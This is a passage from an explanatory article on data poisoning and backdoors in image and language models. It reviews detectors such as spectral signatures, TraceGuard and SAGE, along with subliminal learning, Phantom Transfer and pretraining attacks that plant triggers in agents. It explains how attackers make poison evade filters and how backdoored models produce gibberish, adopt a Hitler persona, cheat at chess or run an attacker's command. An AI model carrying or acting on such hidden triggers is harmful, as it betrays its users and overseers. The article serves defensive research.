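In the example with 10,000 measurements, the poisoned examples would stand out if the developer looked along the direction in which all the measurements rise together. Clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, while the poisoned ones are at 100. But that direction is hard to find without knowing what the attacker did.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to find it. They look at a model's internal representations, because training strengthens whatever helps the model predict the labels, and a trigger predicts the attacker's label very well. When they tried the same calculation on the raw images, ordinary variation between the pictures hid the poison. The method has five steps:

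1. Train a model on the suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the internal representation *R*(*x*) of every example and subtract the class average, so that the representations are centred on zero.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the centred representations vary most. A standard technique called singular value decomposition does this.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, which measures how far the example lies along it on either side:

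$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Discard the examples with the highest scores in each class and train a new model on the rest. The number discarded per class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects.

The method depends on the poison being the main cause of variation in its class. Suppose the representations of clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned examples make up a share *q* of the class and are centred at a distance *d* from the centre of the clean ones. The poison then adds *q*(1 − *q*)*d*² to the variance (the standard deviation squared) along the line between the two centres. If *q* is 5% and *d* is 12, the poison adds 6.8 to an ordinary variance of 1, so *v* will lie almost exactly along that line. A typical poisoned example will score about 130, while a clean example three standard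 deviations from the clean centre, on the side away from the poison, will score about 13.

If the share falls to 0.1% at the same distance, the added variance is only 0.14. The main direction will probably reflect something else, such as the lighting in the photographs, and the scores will be of little use for finding the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated well enough if *d*² is at least 6σ²/*q*, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. This requires a distance of about 11σ for a 5% share and about 77σ for 0.1%. The 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but rarer poison clearly has to lie further away for the method to find it.

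Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabeled images, each with a small mark, to one class. In nine of the sixteen main tests, one round of filtering removed every poisoned image. In the worst test, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the retrained model gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of images with the mark, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets".

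The filter discards images from every class, because the developer does not know which one contains the poison. A developer who allows for 250 poisoned images will discard 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Even if the filter catches all the poison, at least 3,500 of the discarded images are harmless, which is about 7% of the clean dataset.

Attackers can also make poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks (2019)*, the poisoned images have correct labels, do not show the trigger, and have nearly the same internal representations as clean images. The researchers ran the spectral signatures filter on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the poisoned class already known. The filter flagged 135 images in each set. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter found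 almost half of the poisoned images.

Correct labels are only part of the explanation. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) wrote their own version of the method and tested it on CIFAR-10. Against a simple attack that poisoned 1.5% of the dataset with wrong labels, it raised the model's accuracy on images with the trigger only from 20% to 31%. Against a clean-label attack of the same size, it raised that accuracy from 76% to 85%, about the same as the model's accuracy on clean images. The method's success seems to depend on how far apart the poisoned and clean data lie in a particular model, which a developer can't know in advance. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models trained on computer code, where backdoors worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

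### When a backdoor is also a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features, which are any patterns in the data that help a model predict a label. If they are right, better detectors alone would not be enough to tell poisoned examples from ordinary ones.

To illustrate this, they pasted realistic hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and kept the label "cat". A model trained on these images tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. An attacker could use this as a backdoor, but someone might also build the same dataset innocently from pictures by owners who dress up their cats.

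An attacker's image dataset could be identical, file for file, to one made without any attacker. Any detector that examines only the files must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. To detect attacks, the developer therefore needs either information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied the images, or an assumption about how attacks differ from natural data.

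Backdoors can arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to classify them as deer. They also show that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball", though this example is weaker because the picture now does contain a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models (2022)* reports that image models trained on clean data have natural counterparts of most types of planted backdoor.

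Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with reasoning and examples, not with a formal proof that detection is impossible. The claim also does not mean that detectors are useless. A bright square in the same corner of 500 otherwise unrelated pictures is probably not a natural feature, and a filter that assumes so will usually be right. But every defence rests on some assumption of this kind, and each assumption has exceptions:

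| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different internal representations | The attacker makes the representations overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the image | The trigger is larger but looks ordinary, like a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | The labels are correct, so the examples do help |
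| The natural features needed for good accuracy appear in more examples than an attacker can poison | The model needs rare features too |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they let *g*(*k*) be a model's average score for the labeled answer on examples with a certain feature, when exactly *k* of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the improvement from adding one more:

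$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

One extra photograph of a rare dog breed may help a model a lot with that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. An extra photograph with grass in it changes very little, so grass is a weak feature. The assumption is that the backdoor is stronger, by some fixed margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues' method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one that most steeply raises the model's score for a label as more examples containing it are added to the training set. The argument is that an attacker who wants a useful backdoor can't easily avoid a steep rise, because the model rarely gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs when trained without poison and usually does when trained with all of it. An ordinary feature, such as a rare breed of dog, might still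 be stronger than the backdoor, and the method would then flag pictures of the breed. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the attacker's. This is a good answer for a developer who only wants a robust model, but not for one who wants to know whether an attack took place.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and provided a simple formula can predict each training example's effect on the model, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to a mathematical problem. Solving it exactly is too hard at this scale, so they tested an approximate version as a filter against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Before filtering, the models' accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. After filtering, it was between 83% and 85% in every case, within about a percentage point of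 their accuracy on clean images.

For each experiment, they estimated the strength of features by training 100,000 small models on random parts of the dataset. Nobody could train that many large language models. They then discarded the most suspicious 10% of the images, or 20% in one experiment. When 1.5% of the dataset was poisoned, at least 85% of the discarded images were harmless. Because the filter always discards the highest-ranked images, it would remove thousands of images even from a dataset that nobody had attacked.

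### Two detectors from 2026

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is also based on a requirement that an attacker cannot avoid. Poisoned examples may look normal individually, but together they must push the model towards the attacker's goal, so they may leave patterns across the dataset.

TraceGuard checks datasets of images paired with captions. It uses existing models to take six measurements of each pair, so the developer does not have to train on the suspect data first. For example, it finds the images that most resemble a given one and checks whether their captions are also alike. If an attacker has attached the same phrase to pictures of many different things, the captions will resemble each other more than the pictures do. Other measurements count repeated phrases or test whether a caption fits better with a phrase removed. TraceGuard then combines the measurements into five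 rankings, looks for pairs near the top of several, and calculates from the data how many to remove.

Across 19 attack setups, the TraceGuard filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the setups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after TraceGuard's filtering, though one of those attacks had barely worked before it. But removing most of the poison did not always help. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, and the success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing all of the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

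Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. Changing both the images and the wording reduced the share of poison TraceGuard caught to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. This supports the idea that hiding poison can make it less effective. Alternating between two versions of a phrase weakened the attack less. TraceGuard caught only 12.7% of that poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

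When no poison was present, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the data in single-source datasets and 20% of the data in one that combined several sources. A mixed dataset contains more unusual relationships between pictures and text, and real web data are usually mixed. Li and colleagues warn that removal should not count as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

SAGE, the detector that Han and colleagues propose, uses outside information. It assumes that an expert has confirmed a few examples as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the standard set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in all. A separate model, trained on a different image collection, places similar images close together. SAGE then compares each remaining image with the 22, giving the closest ones the most weight, to estimate the probability that the image is poisoned. It removes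 every image with a probability of 0.5 or more.

Han and colleagues planted 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, using three clean-label attacks that need no trigger. On average, a defense called SAGE found at least 480 of them and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were harmless. Against one of these attacks, an older defense called EPIC discarded about 20,000 images but found fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned images.

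SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, where it found about half of the poisoned images, although this was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It also did less well against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, which still worked 13–46% of the time after filtering. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who tries to evade it, but they suggest that making the poisoned examples less alike might work.

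SAGE's need for two confirmed poisoned images is hard to meet. A company that has them already knows about the attack and has an expert who can recognise it, while the engineer at the online shop had neither. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset after an attack has been discovered than to discovering the attack. Defences that start from examples presumed clean have a related weakness, because some of those examples may be poisoned. Han and colleagues cite tests of five such defences, all of which failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

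### The arithmetic of rarity

In some tests, about half of the images SAGE removed were harmless, even though its false positive rate (the share of harmless images it wrongly flagged) was at most about 1%. This happened because harmless images outnumbered poisoned ones by 99 to 1. In a web corpus, the ratio may be millions to one.

In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and others, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If a corpus of 1 billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about 1 million harmless ones. That false positive rate is much lower than those of SAGE or TraceGuard, yet only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need more than eight years of full-time work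 to read them all, and might still miss clean-label poison.

The developer can discard everything the detector flags without reading it. This removes only 0.1% of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents, probably too few to matter. The detector might flag text in a rare language or on an unusual subject much more often than ordinary English news, but discarding it all would still be worthwhile for many developers.

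The filter may therefore protect the model without revealing that anyone attacked it. Nor can people detect the attack from the number of flagged documents. If the detector flags harmless documents independently of one another, the total will vary by chance by about 1,000 between similar corpora, while the attack adds fewer than 250. Nobody has a reason to investigate, and the attacker can try again with more documents.

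| | 250 poisoned documents | 25,000 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents flagged | About 248 | 24,750 |
| Harmless documents flagged | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Poisoned share of flagged documents | About 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in 41 |
| Poisoned documents left after filtering | 2 or 3 | 250 |

An attacker who expects the filter can plant 25,000 documents, only 0.0025% of the corpus, and 250 will remain after filtering. The larger attack is easier to notice, because it increases the number of flagged documents by about 2.5%. But the developer would have to know the normal false positive rate very precisely to recognise that increase as an attack, and the rate will change whenever the mix of websites does.

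The calculation also assumes that the detector has the same 99% chance of catching each poisoned document. If an attacker produces all the documents in the same way, the detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one of their attacks, TraceGuard worked well on a dataset that was 20% poisoned but missed the poison at all four levels they tried below 5%.

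## Can data that are true or look harmless carry an attack?

In the clean-label experiments, the attacker altered the pictures but kept the labels correct. An attacker targeting a language model may not have to falsify anything. Researchers have fine-tuned models on genuine bird names and on lists of numbers, and the models acquired behaviour that none of the examples described.

These two results probably have different explanations. The bird names have meaning, and a model that sees many of them can infer what kind of writer would use them. The numbers have no visible connection to the behaviour they transmit, so a reader who understood every example would still find nothing wrong.

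### Facts that are harmless one at a time

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird. The answers were 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The fine-tuned model then wrote as if it were still the nineteenth century, even on subjects other than birds, for example giving the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. An ornithologist who checked the dataset might have marked the names as outdated, but would have had no reason to expect the model to write differently about technology.

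An attacker could exploit the same effect. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes, all of which fit Adolf Hitler. In one, the person's favourite music is Wagner. No single answer is harmful or enough to identify Hitler, but a model fine-tuned on all of them took on the persona of Hitler and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a trigger, in which Betley and colleagues mixed the 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones that the model itself had written. Less than 3% of that dataset was poisoned, and the persona appeared only when the trigger was present.

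Someone who checks one answer at a time will miss this attack, because the answers are strong evidence only when combined. Suppose each answer is three times as likely to come from Hitler as from somebody else. A single answer, such as liking Wagner, is weak evidence, since millions of people would give it. But ten independent answers of this kind are together 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely to come from Hitler. Training may similarly strengthen whatever the examples have in common, though nobody has shown that models calculate anything like these odds.

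A filter can't simply reject every collection of biographical details, because some describe benign figures. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses the same design for 44 characters, but puts the details in prompts instead of training data. Twenty of the characters are benign, including Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela.

Checking the dataset as a whole can work if the checker knows what to look for. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave a language model a full description of the Hitler attack and had it review the data. The model flagged every poisoned example and only 0.07% of the harmless ones. It also caught every poisoned example in another of Betley and colleagues' datasets, about Israeli dishes, where comparing word frequencies caught none. Detection is much harder for a developer who doesn't know which person or subject to look for.

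Betley and colleagues also describe inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour appears in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it took on the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. The model presumably knew both films from pretraining. No search of the fine-tuning data could have found the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reproduced an inductive backdoor in another model, Qwen3-8B, and found that internal features common to several other backdoors did not capture it.

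### Examples that depend on their neighbours

Betley and colleagues found that the bird names had a much weaker effect on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Clarke and colleagues made the effect much stronger in two such models by adding harmless data.

Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael in front of each request whose answer was an outdated bird name. After fine-tuning on 600 of these examples, the models showed a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice received bird names from the same book that are still in use. The share rose to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, but stayed low for users with other names.

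Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data alone, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so training can link the old-fashioned style to bird requests and leave other conversations almost unchanged. The clean examples contain bird requests without old-fashioned answers. Once they are added, only the name Michael predicts the style, and the name can also appear in conversations about other subjects.

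Testing data in batches can therefore miss an attack. A developer could fine-tune a trial model on a suspicious batch, see hardly any change, and then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. However, the good data had to resemble the poison, and mixing in general instructions and answers did not create a backdoor in the bird experiment. Clarke and colleagues used small models and a lenient automatic judge of the persona, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

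### Numbers that transmit a preference

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, is a cheap way to pass on a skill. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, that distillation can also pass on other traits.

Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the owl instruction. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that this student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained other students on numbers from a model without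 that instruction, and these students did not acquire the preference. Teachers fine-tuned to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers for each teacher and confirmed the main finding. They also tried politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some preferences moved the wrong way, and one of the three models they tested, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

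They also trained a simple classifier to tell whether a list of numbers came from a teacher that favoured pandas or from a control teacher. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A more powerful classifier might do better, but this one had a large advantage over a real inspector because it had learned from examples that were already sorted.

Data other than numbers can also carry the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new fine-tuning tasks. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues found that a preference learned from numbers can affect pictures. When they used the student to interpret prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the favoured animal more often.

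### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, that step cannot move the student away from the goal, whatever inputs the researchers use.

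An invented model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, shows how this works. Both start at 0. The model's tendency to name owls is *u* + *v*, and its answer to a number question is *u* + *v*/2. Training on owls moves both of the teacher's parameters to 0.1, which also raises its answer to the number question to 0.15. The student is trained only on that answer. Training moves the student's own answer toward 0.15 by raising *u* twice as fast as *v*, perhaps to 0.06 and 0.03. The student's tendency to name owls is now 0.09, although nobody trained it on owls.

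For a real model, let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the teacher's small change in parameters, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes with each parameter on the chosen inputs. The teacher's outputs then shift by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own change Δ<sub>S</sub> is approximately *ηJ*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where *η* is a positive step size. Multiplying the two changes together gives:

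$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\Delta_T^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. The inputs affect *J*, and so change only how much of the trait the student picks up.

The argument holds only if the student and teacher start with the same parameters. Otherwise, the student's table differs from the teacher's and the product is no longer a square. In the invented example, if a student's number answer were still *u* + *v*/2 but its tendency to name owls were *v* − *u*, the same training step would lower that tendency to −0.03.

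The theorem does not predict how strong the effect will be. It also covers only a single small training step towards the teacher's exact outputs, while the owl student took many steps on sampled text that the researchers had filtered. The owl teacher's preference came from an instruction, not from a change to its parameters. The theorem therefore only partly explains the result.

### How much the shared starting point matters

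Early experiments were consistent with the theorem. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the question more closely with small Pythia models, which come in versions with different initial parameters and different orders of training data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and their preference for it typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial parameters and the data order differed, only 19% did so, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

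A shared start is not necessary, but it made a large difference to these models. The gap was smaller in a second family, OLMo, where the typical rises were 9.6 points with a shared start and 2.5 without one. A shared start had no consistent effect when students learned from the teacher's full table of probabilities for the next piece of text instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues note that the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that had made the students worse at ordinary language.

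Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of extra parameters and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Before fine-tuning, one student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in 50.4% with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

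"Artifact" is probably too strong, because Tang and colleagues found the effect after fine-tuning whole Pythia models. Clarke and colleagues also found it in Gemma, but in most of those runs it vanished with further training. The effect is real but depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model, which an attacker does not usually choose.

More complex behaviour can also pass between copies of one model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on numbers the teacher generated then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, a student tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, up from 10.9% before fine-tuning. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next pieces of text. Someone who can only add finished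 text to a dataset does not supply those probabilities.

### Filtering and paraphrasing

Draganov and colleagues designed an attack, Phantom Transfer, that works on finished text and across model families. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They then removed answers that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target, and answers in which a language model detected favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

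Student models from several model families acquired the preference. Draganov and colleagues then tested eleven defences on the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target in answer to questions about favourites, after training on text from the Gemma-3 teacher. The judge was a language model given a full description of the attack, and the paraphrasing model rewrote every answer.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by the informed judge | Paraphrased |
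|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The low rate is less surprising because the researchers had already used the same model to remove anything it found suspicious. Paraphrasing was a fairer test, and it weakened most of the attacks without reliably stopping them. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but the preference for Stalin fell by three quarters. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, the preference for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%.

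The text may also contain faint clues to the target. Some answers that the judge removed were recognisably British, including one that mentioned bin liners. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, and that the remaining answers still contain such associations. If so, Phantom Transfer resembles the Hitler dataset more than the numbers, because many weak clues add up. A classifier trained on examples of the poison correctly identified the target, or its absence, only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it still eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini, but left the preference for the United Kingdom unchanged.

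Gisler and colleagues instead gave the preference to the paraphrasing model itself. They told a small version of GPT-4.1 to love dolphins and had it faithfully rewrite sentences on other subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on neutral paraphrases. The gain was almost as large, 18.1 points, when every sentence criticised dolphins. However, only two of the five animals they tried showed a strong effect, and the teacher and student were the same model.

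Another approach ignores what the examples mean and estimates how strongly each one pushes the model towards a particular answer. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, found that this sometimes separated influential lists of numbers from unimportant ones. For one Qwen model, it worked well for a preference for dogs but less well for a preference for elephants. For an OLMo model, it hardly worked when they ranked whole lists. The developer must also know which answer to test for, and would have little reason to test for a preference for dogs.

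Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, changed the training instead of the data. Their method penalises the student model for moving away from the original model early in fine-tuning, then gradually relaxes the penalty. With worked solutions to mathematics problems as training data, it reduced the average rise in the unwanted preference from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. The gain in mathematical accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Developers don't need to know the trait in advance to use the method. However, the tests covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters and mild traits such as favourite animals.

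### What the attacker has to control

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote or selected the whole fine-tuning dataset. An attacker who posts pages on the internet has far less control, and later training may weaken whatever the model learned from them. Clarke and colleagues say that they did not test pretraining.

The success of the Phantom Transfer attack depended on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data, not their number. Its main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When Draganov and colleagues diluted them, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If the same were true of a pretraining corpus of 1 billion documents, a 40% share would mean 400 million poisoned documents.

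Other effects need much less poisoned data. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B began learning to answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael, after training on about 500 poisoned lists of numbers among 100,000 clean ones. With 5,000 poisoned lists, it answered 72% of such prompts in German. But the clean lists had the same format as the poisoned ones, which is easier to arrange in a narrow fine-tuning dataset than in a general web corpus.

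Suppliers of fine-tuning data, including synthetic data (data written by a model), are therefore best placed to carry out such an attack. They could also pass on a trait accidentally if the model that wrote the data had a preference nobody had noticed. A developer who later discovered the preference could not tell from the numbers or paraphrases whether somebody had planted it.

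## How few poisoned examples are enough, and do tests of the finished model reveal them?

Experiments since 2025 have undermined, for simple backdoors, the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a language model's training data. Researchers once held this assumption, which suggested that the largest models were fairly safe because the attacker would need to plant more text as the dataset grew. Even 0.1% of a large pretraining corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

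### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

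The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The intended backdoor would make a model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

To measure success, the team used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. For a text of *N* tokens, it is:

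$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each poisoned model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

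The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and in those cases the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

### A constant count and a constant percentage

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table compares the smallest and largest models, each with its standard amount of text.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
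|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the corpus | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents needed at 0.1%, a share used in earlier research | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked on both the smaller and the larger model. If success depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the larger model would have required about 5,400.

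One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. But the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed about the same when Souly and colleagues changed only the amount of text, not the model size. This may be because clean documents that never contain the trigger have almost no influence on what the model learns to write after it, so adding more of them barely counteracts the poison. The preferences in the Phantom Transfer experiments had no trigger, so every clean answer to a similar question could weaken them, which may be why the proportion of poison mattered there.

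Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the second attack.

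The figure of 250 comes from tests of one kind of document and one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Gibberish could embarrass a company or make its product unusable, but it would not let an attacker steal anything. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and commercial models can be much larger. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

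### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on poisoned data, then fine-tuned them to be helpful and harmless chatbots. They tried four attacks, which aimed to make a model produce gibberish, make false claims, obey harmful requests or reveal its prompt. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

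Souly and colleagues call the evidence up to 2025 inconclusive. In their own test of the language-switching backdoor, further training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps slowly weakened it. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they could not tell why from only three mixtures.

The most thorough test so far is more worrying. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poisoned, then put each model through three further stages of training on clean data, including practice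 at computer tasks.

They tried two triggers. One was a company's name in a file path, an ordinary string that might appear in a request from someone who works there. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

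| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance of success on a single attempt is lower. Even so, an attacker may get many attempts if many people use the agent.

The backdoor barely showed right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format the team used to test it. It emerged during the first stage of fine-tuning on clean data. A developer who tested the model before fine-tuning, even with the correct trigger, might therefore have wrongly concluded that the pretraining data were safe.

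This attack needed much more poison than the gibberish backdoor did. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the corpus is roughly 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare trigger, again with 32 attempts per prompt. That result comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. All three model sizes were trained on the same corpus, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grow. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to a given amount of poison.

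### False medical information

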